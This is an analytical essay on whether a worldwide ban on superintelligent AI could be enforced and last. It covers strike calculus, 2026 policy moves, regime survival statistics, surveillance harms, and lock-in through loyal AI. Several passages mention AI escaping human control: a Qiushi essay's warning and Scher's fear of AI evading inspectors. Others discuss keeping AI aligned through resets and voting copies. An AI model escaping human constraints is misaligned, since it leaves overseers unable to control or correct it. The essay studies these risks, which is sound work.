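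Suppose a strike on a nuclear power's project has a 20 per cent chance of starting a war that kills 500 million people, an expected loss of 100 million lives. If the project has a 10 per cent chance of killing all 8.2 billion people, the expected loss from leaving it alone is 820 million lives, and a government that counted only these deaths would strike. If the chance is 1 per cent, the expected loss is 82 million and the government would hold back. It would strike only if it put the chance above about 1.2 per cent, or 2.4 per cent if a strike would only halve the danger. A threat to strike is therefore believable only if the violator thinks the enforcer takes the danger very seriously. A government racing to build the technology has probably decided that the danger is small, and may assume that its rivals secretly agree.

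Scher and colleagues mention some ways to avoid this choice, though they leave them out of their draft:

- American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres, so that either side could permanently shut down the other's chips.
- New chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences.
- Both powers could put their most important AI infrastructure in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it.

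These ideas resemble Deudney's mutual restraint more than Baruch's punishments, and they look more promising than bombing because disabling a chip need not kill anyone. But they cover only chips that the inspectors know about. Each side's hospitals and banks might also depend on those chips, and it would fear that the other might switch them off in an unrelated dispute, over Taiwan for example. Each would have to trust its rival not to do this, even if it did not trust that rival to keep the ban.

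### Where governments stood in late 2026

No government has come close to accepting any of this. In the United States, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety on 29 September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they added in December. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee that will review its compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

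The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. That would be a large change of approach. When the administration announced the accord, the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

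Other countries have mostly issued declarations. On 9 November six of them, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies. The United States and China did not sign. The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents, but they agreed on no deadlines or common limits on risk.

Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to develop a worldwide framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant agreeing on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods of verifying risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)),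 but he did not ask for a ban.

He made his first appeal at a summit in Barbados, where many participants wanted more access to AI. The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants supported an initiative to keep advanced models under human control, but also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips for poorer countries. A coalition that wanted to restrict chips would have to offer these countries something in return.

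The most surprising document was an essay published in November in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main theoretical journal. It warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The essay does not commit the government to anything, but Chinese leaders' beliefs matter because, in the calculation above, a government that put the risk of catastrophe above about 7 per cent would prefer to keep a ban, provided it trusted the United States to do the same.

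| | Legally binding? | Limits on what developers may build | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | Companies' own standards | Auditors the companies hire | None |
| Paris Call | No | None | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | None |
| Guterres's framework | Nobody has drafted it | Common baselines, not yet agreed | Independent overseers | Not specified |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Yes, if states adopted it | A worldwide cap on training | American, Chinese and coalition inspectors | Sanctions, sabotage, military strikes |

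None of the three official efforts would ban anyone from training a more powerful model. Scher and colleagues set out six stages from the present to a world that can build superintelligent AI safely, and their treaty takes effect only in the fourth. The first stage begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese heads of state on responsible AI development, and neither the accord nor the Paris Call contains one.

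## How long could such a regime last?

Scher and colleagues think a halt to AI development might have to last for decades. A ban on a weapon with no defence might have to last for as long as anyone could make the weapon. Even a small yearly risk of collapse adds up over such periods. If the risk *r* is the same every year, the chance that a regime still exists after *t* years is

S(t) = (1 − r)^t

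This is Sotos's formula with one overall risk instead of separate risks from many actors. When *r* is small, half of such regimes would collapse within about 0.69/*r* years.

| Yearly risk of collapse | Half are gone after | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 5% | practically none |
| 1% | 69 years | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.3% | 231 years | 74% | 5% |
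| 0.07% | 990 years | 93% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 years | 99% | 90% |

If a regime has a 1 per cent risk of collapse each year, its chance of lasting a thousand years is only about 4 in 100,000. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need a yearly risk of about 0.07 per cent, or one collapse in about 1,400 years. Nobody could confirm from experience that the risk was that low. Even a century without a collapse would only just rule out a yearly risk of 3 per cent, because about one regime in twenty with that risk would last a century anyway.

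The risk may also change. If a regime got through its first 50 years at 1 per cent a year and then cut the risk to 0.01 per cent, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be about 55 per cent. Uncertainty about *r* also raises the estimated chance of survival. If there is a 90 per cent chance that *r* is 1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it is 0.01 per cent, the chance of lasting a thousand years is about 9 per cent, nearly all of it from the second possibility. Over such a long time, the estimate depends mostly on whether an exceptionally stable kind of regime is possible at all.

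### How long states and treaties have lasted

The history of premodern states gives some idea of a regime's normal risk of ending. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) studied how long such states lasted, using methods for studying human deaths. Their sample covered 324 states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. A state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, unlike a person's risk of dying, which doubles about every six or seven years. Some states lasted for millennia, but the early rise in risk means that a regime with a good record in its first decades might be less safe in its second century.

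Most of these states had neighbours who could conquer them, and a world government would have none. But an institution can also survive after it stops doing its original job. Japan's imperial family has reigned for about 1,500 years, though other people governed for most of that time. A ban could decay in the same way, leaving an inspectorate that had offices and staff but no longer inspected anything important.

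Treaties without an end date don't always last either. The United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002 and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. Five other well-known treaties are still in force, covering outer space, nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, chemical weapons and the ozone layer. Two of the seven have ended in a combined total of about 293 years, which gives each treaty a yearly risk of roughly 0.7 per cent. At that rate, about half would be gone after a century and about one in a thousand would last a thousand years.

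This is a small, hand-picked sample, so the true rate could easily be two or three times higher or lower. Both treaties that ended were between Washington and Moscow, which is a bad sign for a ban that depends on two rivals. A ban can also fail long before its treaty ends. The Biological Weapons Convention stayed in force throughout the years when the Soviet Union was violating it.

### Why totalitarian states softened or fell

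A world government with no rivals might last much longer than a treaty. The book chapter *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan 2008) examines the worst version, a totalitarian world government. Its author, the economist Bryan Caplan, points out in *What the Future Holds*, which reprints parts of the chapter, that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. The Nazis ruled Germany for less than 13 years before losing the Second World War. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese live fairly normal lives again and began moving towards a market economy. Caplan asks whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky.

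He treats succession as the most important factor. A ruthless founder eventually dies, and the next leaders may be unwilling to do what kept him in power. In a post for Econlib (2010), he argues that the Soviet Union fell because half-hearted Communists such as Mikhail Gorbachev were in charge. He thinks Stalin would have murdered a few million people and stayed in power.

Foreign rivals make succession harder. A totalitarian state has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world, or it will fall dangerously behind, but what they learn weakens their faith in the system. This took a long time in the Soviet Union. Popov (2014) notes in *How the Soviet Elite Lost Faith in Socialism in the 1980s* that Soviet development looked extremely impressive until the 1970s.

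80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists the changes that Caplan thinks could make such regimes far more stable. If there were one totalitarian world government, or if all governments were totalitarian, people would have no freer society to compare with their own. A single world government would also face no foreign armies. Better surveillance and behavioural engineering would help it control its citizens, and if its leaders lived longer, the problem of succession would arise later.

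In a post for Econlib (2008), Caplan repeats his estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand or more. He admits that this involves guesswork, but it implies a remarkably stable regime. Even if such a government were certain to emerge, its yearly risk of collapse, if constant, would have to be 0.3 per cent. If it had a one in five chance of emerging, the risk would have to be about 0.14 per cent. For comparison, the Soviet Communists lost power after 74 years, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea for 78. Caplan also warns that exaggerated fears of other catastrophes could lead people to create the world government that makes totalitarianism possible. 80,000 Hours thinks the danger of lasting totalitarianism is much smaller than he does.

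### How much difference a ruler's death makes

The political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87 per cent of cases, the regime remained intact through the following year, according to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016). This suggests that Caplan overstates the importance of succession, but a regime can survive its leader and still change course, as Stalin's and Mao's did. A new leader could therefore keep power and stop enforcing a ban.

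A regime with an 87 per cent chance of surviving each ruler's death in office would still be unlikely to last a thousand years. If a ruler died in office every 25 years, the regime would have to survive 40 such deaths, and its chance of doing so would be only about 0.4 per cent (0.87^40).

Ending ageing might not help dictators much. Anders Sandberg used records of political leaders to model how age affects their chance of losing power. He found that without ageing the average dictator would rule for about four years longer than the usual 12 or so (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, *AGI and Lock-in*, 2023). Relatively few dictators die of old age in office, and most fall to ambitious people around them.

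Ending ageing could even provoke revolts. *Alternation through Death* (2018), which covers 160 countries from 1960 to 2008, finds that violent rebellion is less likely under older dictators and attributes this to the shorter wait for them to die. Rivals of a dictator who never aged would have no reason to wait. On the other hand, dictators' average age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, according to Nyrup, in *The Case Against Eternal Life*, so old age may matter more now. Averages also obscure the few rulers whom only death could remove, and those rulers matter most over a thousand years.

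### A regime run by machines

Finnveden and colleagues make the strongest case that such a regime could last. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They claim that a very stable regime would then be feasible, but do not predict that anyone will build one.

The founders would first have to preserve their values in enough detail to settle future disputes. Writing is a poor way to do this, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of a new technology. But the founders could store an AI mind that had studied their aims, and later officials could consult it. *AGI and Lock-in* gives a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction as one example of such an aim. The stored mind could decide whether a new device fell under the ban.

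Digital error correction would keep the stored values from changing. The simplest method is to keep several copies of each bit and go by the majority. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about three times in a million, and the majority of five about once in a hundred million. The institution would also keep copies in many places. If each of ten sites had a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed each year, and the institution replaced its losses annually, the chance of losing all ten in the same year would be one in 10²⁰. This assumes that the sites fail independently, so it does not cover a world war or deliberate sabotage.

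AI systems loyal to the stored values would then do every job the institution depended on, including those of soldiers and administrators. They would have to keep learning about the world, which might change their values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several remedies. The institution could often reset its AI systems to a tested state, start up unchanged copies of the original to judge hard cases, and have many copies vote. If preventing change was its highest priority, it could forbid unsettling philosophical ideas or halt technological progress altogether.

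Finally, the institution would need military and economic power that nobody could challenge. It could then watch everyone closely enough to stop rival weapons programmes. Natural disasters would add little risk. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk from them at about one in 10,000 per century. If that were the only danger, the median survival time would be nearly 700,000 years.

Watching everyone could be expensive at first. Finnveden and colleagues note that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent processors roughly as powerful as a human brain. Using that much computing power to watch each person continuously would cost $87,600 per person a year, or about $718 trillion for 8.2 billion people, nearly six times the world's output. But they report that computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade. To reach the $140 per person in Bostrom's budget, the price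 would have to fall by a factor of 626, which would take 36 years at the slow rate and 11 at the fast one. They also think so much surveillance would probably be unnecessary.

They answer each of the main reasons that past regimes changed or fell:

| Past source of instability | Why it might not apply | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion, as in Nazi Germany | A world government has no foreign enemies | Somebody has united the world |
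| Comparison with richer societies, as in the Soviet Union | There are no other societies to compare it with | People do not compare it with the past |
| Ageing and death of leaders | Medicine may end ageing, and AI systems need not die | Leaders and AI systems keep the same aims |
| New technologies that spread new values, as printing spread Protestantism | A dominant institution can overpower any group that benefits, and major inventions eventually run out | No invention gives a small group a decisive advantage |
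| Coups by soldiers or officials | Loyal AI systems replace them | Somebody has solved alignment |
| Popular revolt | The rebels would be far too weak | The institution has loyal AI and a large military lead |

Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storing information and defending a dominant institution solid, and are less certain that AI systems would stay loyal. They are especially confident that a civilization on Earth could remain stable for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating completely. They think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, unless it met an alien civilization.

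### Loyal machines and a power without rivals

Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, a difficulty researchers call the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues accept this but argue that a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem. It would need AI of only about human ability, it could use slow and wasteful methods because it could forbid competitors, and it could tolerate AI whose values were merely close to the intended ones. All three seem to be real advantages, but the institution could use slow methods safely only after it had become dominant. While it was still competing, it would be under pressure to use whatever AI it had.

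Copies of the same AI system may also fail together. If each of 101 copies had an independent 10 per cent chance of drifting, a majority vote would almost never be wrong. But if a single argument or software flaw misled them all, they would vote unanimously for the wrong answer. For the regime to have even odds of lasting a thousand years, such failures would have to occur less than once in 1,400 years on average, even if nothing else could bring it down. Supervisors could test copies in simulations and inspect their internal workings, but Finnveden and colleagues admit that they have no argument that rules out every source of drift.

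They also assume that one institution is already dominant, or that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to create one. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. In a coalition led by the United States and China, either leader could break the agreement, so the coalition would not dominate its own members.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise and give those systems military power. This would prevent either side from breaking the compromise, but each would have to be sure that the other had not made the systems secretly loyal to itself. Both governments would also have to hand over control of much of their armed forces. The institution would be easier to set up if it started with enough stability for a few decades and improved from there. Most of the risk would then come in those first decades, while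 people still ran it and could change their minds.

### A ban that its enforcers might have to break

A ban on advanced AI could not easily use this method to last, because Finnveden and colleagues rely on human-level AI. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before anyone builds human-level systems that could automate AI research. The first article of their draft treaty forbids every member, including the United States and China, to develop superintelligent AI "by any means". By contrast, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that a dominant institution might need the most advanced AI in the world, and might have to exempt itself from the ban while prohibiting any AI better than its own.

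Baruch's atomic authority would have had a similar exemption, since only it would have been allowed to do research on atomic explosives. An exemption for AI would be riskier. An atomic bomb does nothing until somebody uses it, but Scher and colleagues fear that a sufficiently capable AI could escape anyone's control, including an inspectorate's. The exempt laboratory would also have the technology every government wanted. Whoever ran it might be able to dominate everyone else, so neither the United States nor China could safely let the other run it alone.

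The exemption also conflicts with the reason for the ban. Scher and colleagues want to halt AI mainly because nobody can align it, and until somebody can, no regime can have reliably loyal AI enforcers. Solving alignment would make such enforcers possible, but it would also remove the main reason for the ban, although misuse and other dangers would remain.

Without an exemption, the regime would depend on people, who die, take bribes, lose elections and change their minds. It could still use whatever AI the ban allowed, such as existing models under the draft AI treaty. Finnveden and colleagues think that AI substantially below human level in some areas might be enough for extreme stability. Such AI could help inspectors read code and monitor chips, but it would probably not replace the officials who decide whether to act. A ban without an exemption seems the most plausible form of AI ban,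 and there is little reason to expect it to last a thousand years.

A ban on some other technology would avoid this contradiction. A regime that banned engineered pathogens could use very advanced AI to find illegal laboratories, provided the AI was loyal. But it would have to stop other people from using equally good AI to design pathogens or evade detection, so it might end up restricting AI as well.

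### Pressures that grow over time

Several of the pressures on a ban would probably grow as it aged. Suppose the yearly risk of collapse starts at 0.1 per cent and is 3 per cent higher each year than the year before. Half of such regimes would collapse within about 104 years, compared with 693 years if the risk stayed at 0.1 per cent.

Countries may be more tempted to defect as the forbidden technology becomes more useful or cheaper to develop. Changes in political conditions can also lead them to leave. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland joined the treaty against anti-personnel mines, then left it in late 2025 and early 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders might weigh the risk of a secret superintelligence project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If enough leaders expected the ban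 to fail, each would have a reason to leave before the others did.

Someone may also rediscover the technology. Scher and colleagues worry about approaches to AI that need far less computation than today's and so could escape controls on chips. A regime could try to destroy all knowledge of a forbidden method, but its inspectors must know enough to recognize that method. Suppose one group somewhere rediscovers it every ten years on average, and inspectors stop 99 per cent of these groups. The risk that a group gets past them is then 0.1 per cent a year. If scientific progress led to a rediscovery every year, the risk would rise to 1 per cent a year, and half of such regimes would fail within 69 years.

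A successful ban also removes the evidence that the ban is needed. People could remember the victims of poison gas and atomic bombs, but a ban that prevented superintelligent AI or mirror bacteria would leave no victims to remember. After about 80 years, nearly everyone who had taken part in the original debate would be dead, while the benefits people were giving up might still be obvious.

The draft AI treaty calls for a review conference every three years. These meetings could remind each generation why the ban exists, but they would also give opponents regular opportunities to attack it. Scher and colleagues try to keep the ban from being weakened hastily by requiring the whole Executive Council to agree on any amendment. The same rule would let one member block an amendment without which the ban could not survive.

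Hanson also warns in *Will World Government Rot?* that a world government could decay, and it would have no competitor to replace it. Old software, for example, becomes harder to change as programmers add features and its parts become entangled, and eventually they have to replace it. Legal systems grow more complicated too, and industries innovate less when very few firms dominate them. Hanson's argument complicates Caplan's account of the Soviet Union. Foreign rivals undermined the elite's faith, but they also showed the government where it was falling behind, so a regime without rivals might not notice its own decline.

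Hanson leaves this question open, and suggests that simple institutions with few connected parts might decay less. His evidence is mixed. For example, a firm's risk of dying does not seem to depend on its age. An inspectorate also needs to innovate less than a company does, though it has to keep up with the people trying to evade it.

### Escape into space

People who wanted a forbidden technology might eventually leave Earth and develop it elsewhere. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution might have to prevent unauthorized space travel, because a colony outside its reach could grow strong enough to threaten it. Preventing such travel would be fairly easy now, since rockets are expensive and launches are conspicuous.

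Enforcement would be much harder over long distances. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about 4.2 light years away. If colonists there broke the ban, people on Earth could not find out for 4.2 years, and a police ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take another 42 years to arrive. The colonists would have about 46 years to finish the technology and prepare to defend themselves.

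Finnveden and colleagues reply that every expedition could share the same stable values and a fixed procedure for settling differences. But this again requires loyal AI, because human settlers' descendants might not accept a ban made on a distant planet generations before they were born. The problem is serious for a permanent ban but hardly matters for one that lasts a few decades.

### Planned endings

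A regime is much easier to sustain if it only has to last until researchers solve a particular problem. It could have a 90 per cent chance of lasting 30 years with a yearly risk of failure of 0.35 per cent, but the same chance of lasting a thousand years would require a yearly risk of about 0.01 per cent.

The draft AI treaty has no expiry date, but Scher and colleagues want it to last only while AI development remains catastrophically dangerous. They suggest that governments might lift the restrictions under these conditions:

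- Alignment research has become a strong field that has been solving problems successfully for years.
- Experts agree that they have effective methods for aligning superintelligent AI.
- There are strong controls against misuse and against the spread of dangerous AI.
- A globally monitored project is developing AI with due caution.

Governments might also want to deal with mass unemployment or concentrations of power first. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want governments to prepare for a much longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

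It would be hard to tell when governments had met these conditions. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in AI so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. Under the ban, researchers could test their methods only on weaker systems, so years of success might be a poor guide to what would happen after it was lifted. Experts also disagree widely about the danger, and a few determined sceptics could prevent a consensus for decades. If governments insisted on every condition, a temporary ban could become permanent.

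Ending the ban would also require the whole Executive Council to agree. One member could keep it in force after the rest thought AI was safe, and the others could escape it only by withdrawing and giving up their large chip clusters. A fixed end date would avoid this deadlock, but governments would have a strong reason to prepare for a race starting the day the ban expired.

Some bans could have no planned ending of this kind. If a weapon were easy to make and impossible to defend against, as in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, more research might never make it safe to lift the ban. Even for AI, the proposed ending would not restore today's freedom to develop it. A single monitored project would need protection from secret competitors, so inspectors might have to keep watching chips and researchers long after the ban ended.

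## What harm could the regime itself do?

Officials who could find a secret laboratory anywhere on Earth could use the same surveillance against an opposition party. Even if they never misused that power, they might frighten people out of speaking freely, hold back useful inventions, or turn peaceful citizens against the regime.

### Powers turned on opponents

Some group could capture the regime, taking control of it and using its powers for its own ends. A worldwide ban would give a tyrant much of what they need: lists of scientists, inspectors with the right to enter buildings, and forces that can punish a disobedient government. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, warns that governments might peacefully create such a body to control dangerous technology. Totalitarian leaders could then take it over without conquering anyone, as the Nazis took over the German state.

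Powers can also spread beyond their original purpose without a coup. After the attacks of September 2001, the Patriot Act in the United States made it easier for investigators to search a home secretly and tell the owner later. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, counted 11,129 requests for such searches in the year to September 2013. Only 51 concerned terrorism, and most concerned drugs. This was legal because Congress had not limited the power to terrorism, although fear of terrorism had helped to pass the law.

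In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tested whether surveillance technology helps rulers. They compared 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts. After unrest, local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology. To see whether it worked, they used the weather, which affects how many people protest. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less. The companies that won the contracts also developed more new products, for private customers as well as the government, and became more likely to export.

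This is good evidence that surveillance suppresses local protest. It doesn't show that surveillance could stop a national revolution, or that the protesters' anger went away. But a worldwide regime would buy far more surveillance technology than China's local governments do, and its orders might improve the technology quickly.

People can escape a bad government today if another country lets them in, and more than 40 million refugees have done so. In an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the legal scholar Ilya Somin calls this "foot voting". He considers it better in some ways than voting in elections. A single vote almost never decides the result, so voters have little reason to study the issues, whereas migrants choose which government they live under. Nobody could leave a world government. Somin concedes that such a government might make it easier to move between regions,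 but many governments have restricted movement within their borders.

Starting as a democracy would give only partial protection. Somin imagines a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship. The chance that this happens within a century is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99^100). Somin gives 37 per cent, which is the chance that it does not happen, so the correct figure makes his argument stronger.

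A coup is not the only way to end up with a permanently bad regime. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord describes three kinds of "unrecoverable dystopia", which differ in who wants them:

- **Nobody wants it, but people cannot coordinate to change it.** Every official might privately wish to end a ban but fear that colleagues would report anyone who proposed this.
- **A small group wants it and forces it on everyone else.** This is what capture would usually produce.
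- **Most people want it, but they are mistaken.** One of Ord's examples is a world that gives up technological progress for ever, and so never learns to prevent the natural disaster that eventually destroys it.

Guarding against a coup would do nothing about a harmful ban that most people sincerely supported.

Estimates of the danger are little better than guesses. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of permanent rule at about 0.3 per cent over roughly the next century, with or without a restriction regime. It multiplies a 25 per cent chance that technology makes such rule possible, a 25 per cent chance that someone attempts it and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds. Caplan put the overall chance of a thousand-year totalitarian world government at 5 per cent, but at 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not fall and 25 per cent if only one remains.

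That 250-fold difference exaggerates the danger of uniting the world peacefully, because Caplan's 25 per cent includes cases in which a totalitarian state unites the world by conquest. Still, having nearly 200 independent governments probably gives some protection.

Supporters of an AI ban reply that it would need far less power than a world government. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that governments already regulate a huge number of things, and that nuclear treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. The ban would also bind governments, so officials could not keep superintelligent AI for their own use.

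This is a good reply as long as AI development requires huge data centres. But according to the same page, a laptop might be enough in ten years if chips and methods keep improving. A ban would then have to become more intrusive or be abandoned. One advantage of a treaty led by two rivals over a world government is that American dissidents could still flee to China and Chinese dissidents to America.

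### Watched readers and cautious scientists

Surveillance can change what people do even if no official ever acts on it. In June 2013 the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed how widely the NSA was monitoring the internet. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney used the revelations as a natural experiment in *Chilling Effects* (2016). He tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views fell by 20 to 30 per cent after the revelations, depending on the comparison used. They had been rising before and continued to fall afterwards.

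The Boston Marathon bombing had happened only two months earlier, so fading interest in terrorism could explain part of the fall. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar pattern in Google's records of 282 search terms in 11 countries. After the revelations, people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the American government. The researchers in both studies could not ask individuals why they had changed their habits, but together the studies make fear of surveillance a likely cause.

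This effect is harmful even if it also stops some people from looking for ways to build weapons, as a defender of surveillance might hope. Nearly all readers of an article about al-Qaeda are harmless, and voters need to understand terrorism to judge their governments' response to it. Bostrom himself thinks people might become "blandly conventional" if they believed everything they said was on record.

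The effect could be much stronger under a worldwide regime. American readers in 2013 had courts and a free press to protect them, and most had no reason to think anyone was watching them in particular. People who wore cameras around their necks would know that software was examining everything they did.

Scientists would face the greatest pressure. The United States tightened its controls on research into dangerous germs after 2001, and Beatriz Dias and colleagues (2010) studied the effects through published papers on anthrax and Ebola. Generous new funding helped increase the number of papers and researchers. But each paper cost roughly two to five times as much research money as before, and scientists left the field more quickly than those studying a bacterium outside the controls. The rules may not explain all of the extra cost, since a sudden increase in funding can also make a field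 less efficient.

A ban on research can also make its own errors hard to correct. If a scientist suspects that a banned method is harmless, the best way to prove it might be to try it, which would be a crime. Colleagues who know that inspectors read their messages might avoid discussing the question. Officials would then hear few objections and could conclude that experts agreed with them.

### The cost of things nobody invents

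In 2013, Bostrom defined an existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for a good future. Permanent stagnation would be the second kind, even if nobody died in a disaster and life was pleasant. Later generations would lose everything they could have achieved with better technology, including settling other planets and living much longer lives.

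Whether stagnation is as bad as extinction depends on how much weight one gives to people who do not exist yet. Someone who cares only about people alive today would consider their sudden death far worse than a comfortable but stagnant world. But that person would still have a strong reason to dislike stagnation, because people alive today would keep dying of diseases that better medicine could have cured.

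A selective ban would do less harm, but it could still do a great deal. NASA climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971, mostly by replacing coal. If governments had banned all nuclear technology in 1971 to stop the spread of bombs, those people would probably have died. Ćirković thinks bad political decisions in the 1970s and 1980s prevented cheap nuclear power from spreading more widely, so the actual restrictions may have caused deaths too.

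Small effects on growth also compound. If a ban reduced the growth of world output from 3 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent, output would be 22 per cent lower after 50 years than without the ban, and 39 per cent lower after a century.

Superintelligent AI is the hardest case, because supporters of the technology expect it to speed up nearly every other kind of invention. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would prevent beneficial uses of AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Their exemptions for medicine and other specific tasks would reduce the loss, but nobody knows by how much.

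In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to measure what people alive today would lose by waiting. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day. Superintelligence might cure the diseases of old age and keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At a 20-year-old's yearly risk of death, people would live about 1,400 years on average. Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left.

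If superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, building it increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average remaining life, for a total of 60, it would be worth building only if *x* were below 33 per cent.

The simple formula compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but governments could also wait while researchers make it safer. Bostrom assumes that each person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying in any year before it arrives, so a year's delay means that 2.5 per cent of people miss the benefit. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent today, a year of safety research would have to cut it to about 18 per cent or lower for the delay to be worthwhile.

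This overstates the harm of a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. That is 0.76 per cent of the world's population, less than a third of the rate in Bostrom's model. With the real death rate, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by a little over half a percentage point. The overstatement is smaller for longer delays, because everyone alive today is getting older. During a 30-year ban, nearly 1.9 billion people would die at the present rate. The ban would not have caused those deaths, but superintelligence might have prevented some of them.

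In a more detailed version of the model, the best plan is often to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would rule this out, because it would stop development before anyone builds such a system. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

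In his model, if medicine greatly reduced deaths from ageing without superintelligence, far fewer people would die during a delay, and it might then make sense to wait 50 years for the risk to fall. Medical research that the ban permitted could therefore make a long ban easier to justify. Until then, old and sick people have more to lose from waiting than healthy young people do.

*Full speed ahead*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström, calls the support for faster AI development in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The greatest weakness of Bostrom's model is that it counts only people who already exist. He acknowledges this, and adds in a note introducing an online version that a full judgment would have to include other important factors. In a 2003 essay he counted future people as well, and concluded that cutting the risk of existential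 catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The harm from a long ban therefore ranges from enormous to negligible, depending on how much future people count, which is a moral question that no experiment can settle.

### Thiel's objection

The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded the surveillance company Palantir, believes that stagnation and tyranny come together. He presents this as a theory about the Antichrist, the false saviour who in Christian tradition deceives the world before its end. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), he told audiences that the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". In Thiel's account, this ruler would talk constantly about catastrophe and promise "peace and safety".

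*EA as Antichrist*, a post on the forum of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI safety, restates Thiel's argument without the theology. Totalitarian governments often gain power by promising to protect people from some greater threat. Advocates of AI regulation exaggerate such a threat and ask for costly restrictions to prevent it. AI is the only technology still advancing quickly, so the restrictions would end growth. People would then fight over a fixed supply of wealth, and governments would become more autocratic. Thiel accepts that AI is dangerous but thinks a society without growth is more dangerous.

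Thiel is right that frightened people often look to a stronger authority. In an interview quoted by d'Ancona, in *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, he called "one-world governance" the default political answer to existential risks, and Bostrom's argument leads in that direction. The link Thiel draws between slow growth and autocracy is weaker. Japan has remained a democracy despite very slow growth since the early 1990s. A few decades of slow growth in one rich country are a poor guide to centuries without growth everywhere, but Thiel doesn't supply the evidence his argument needs.

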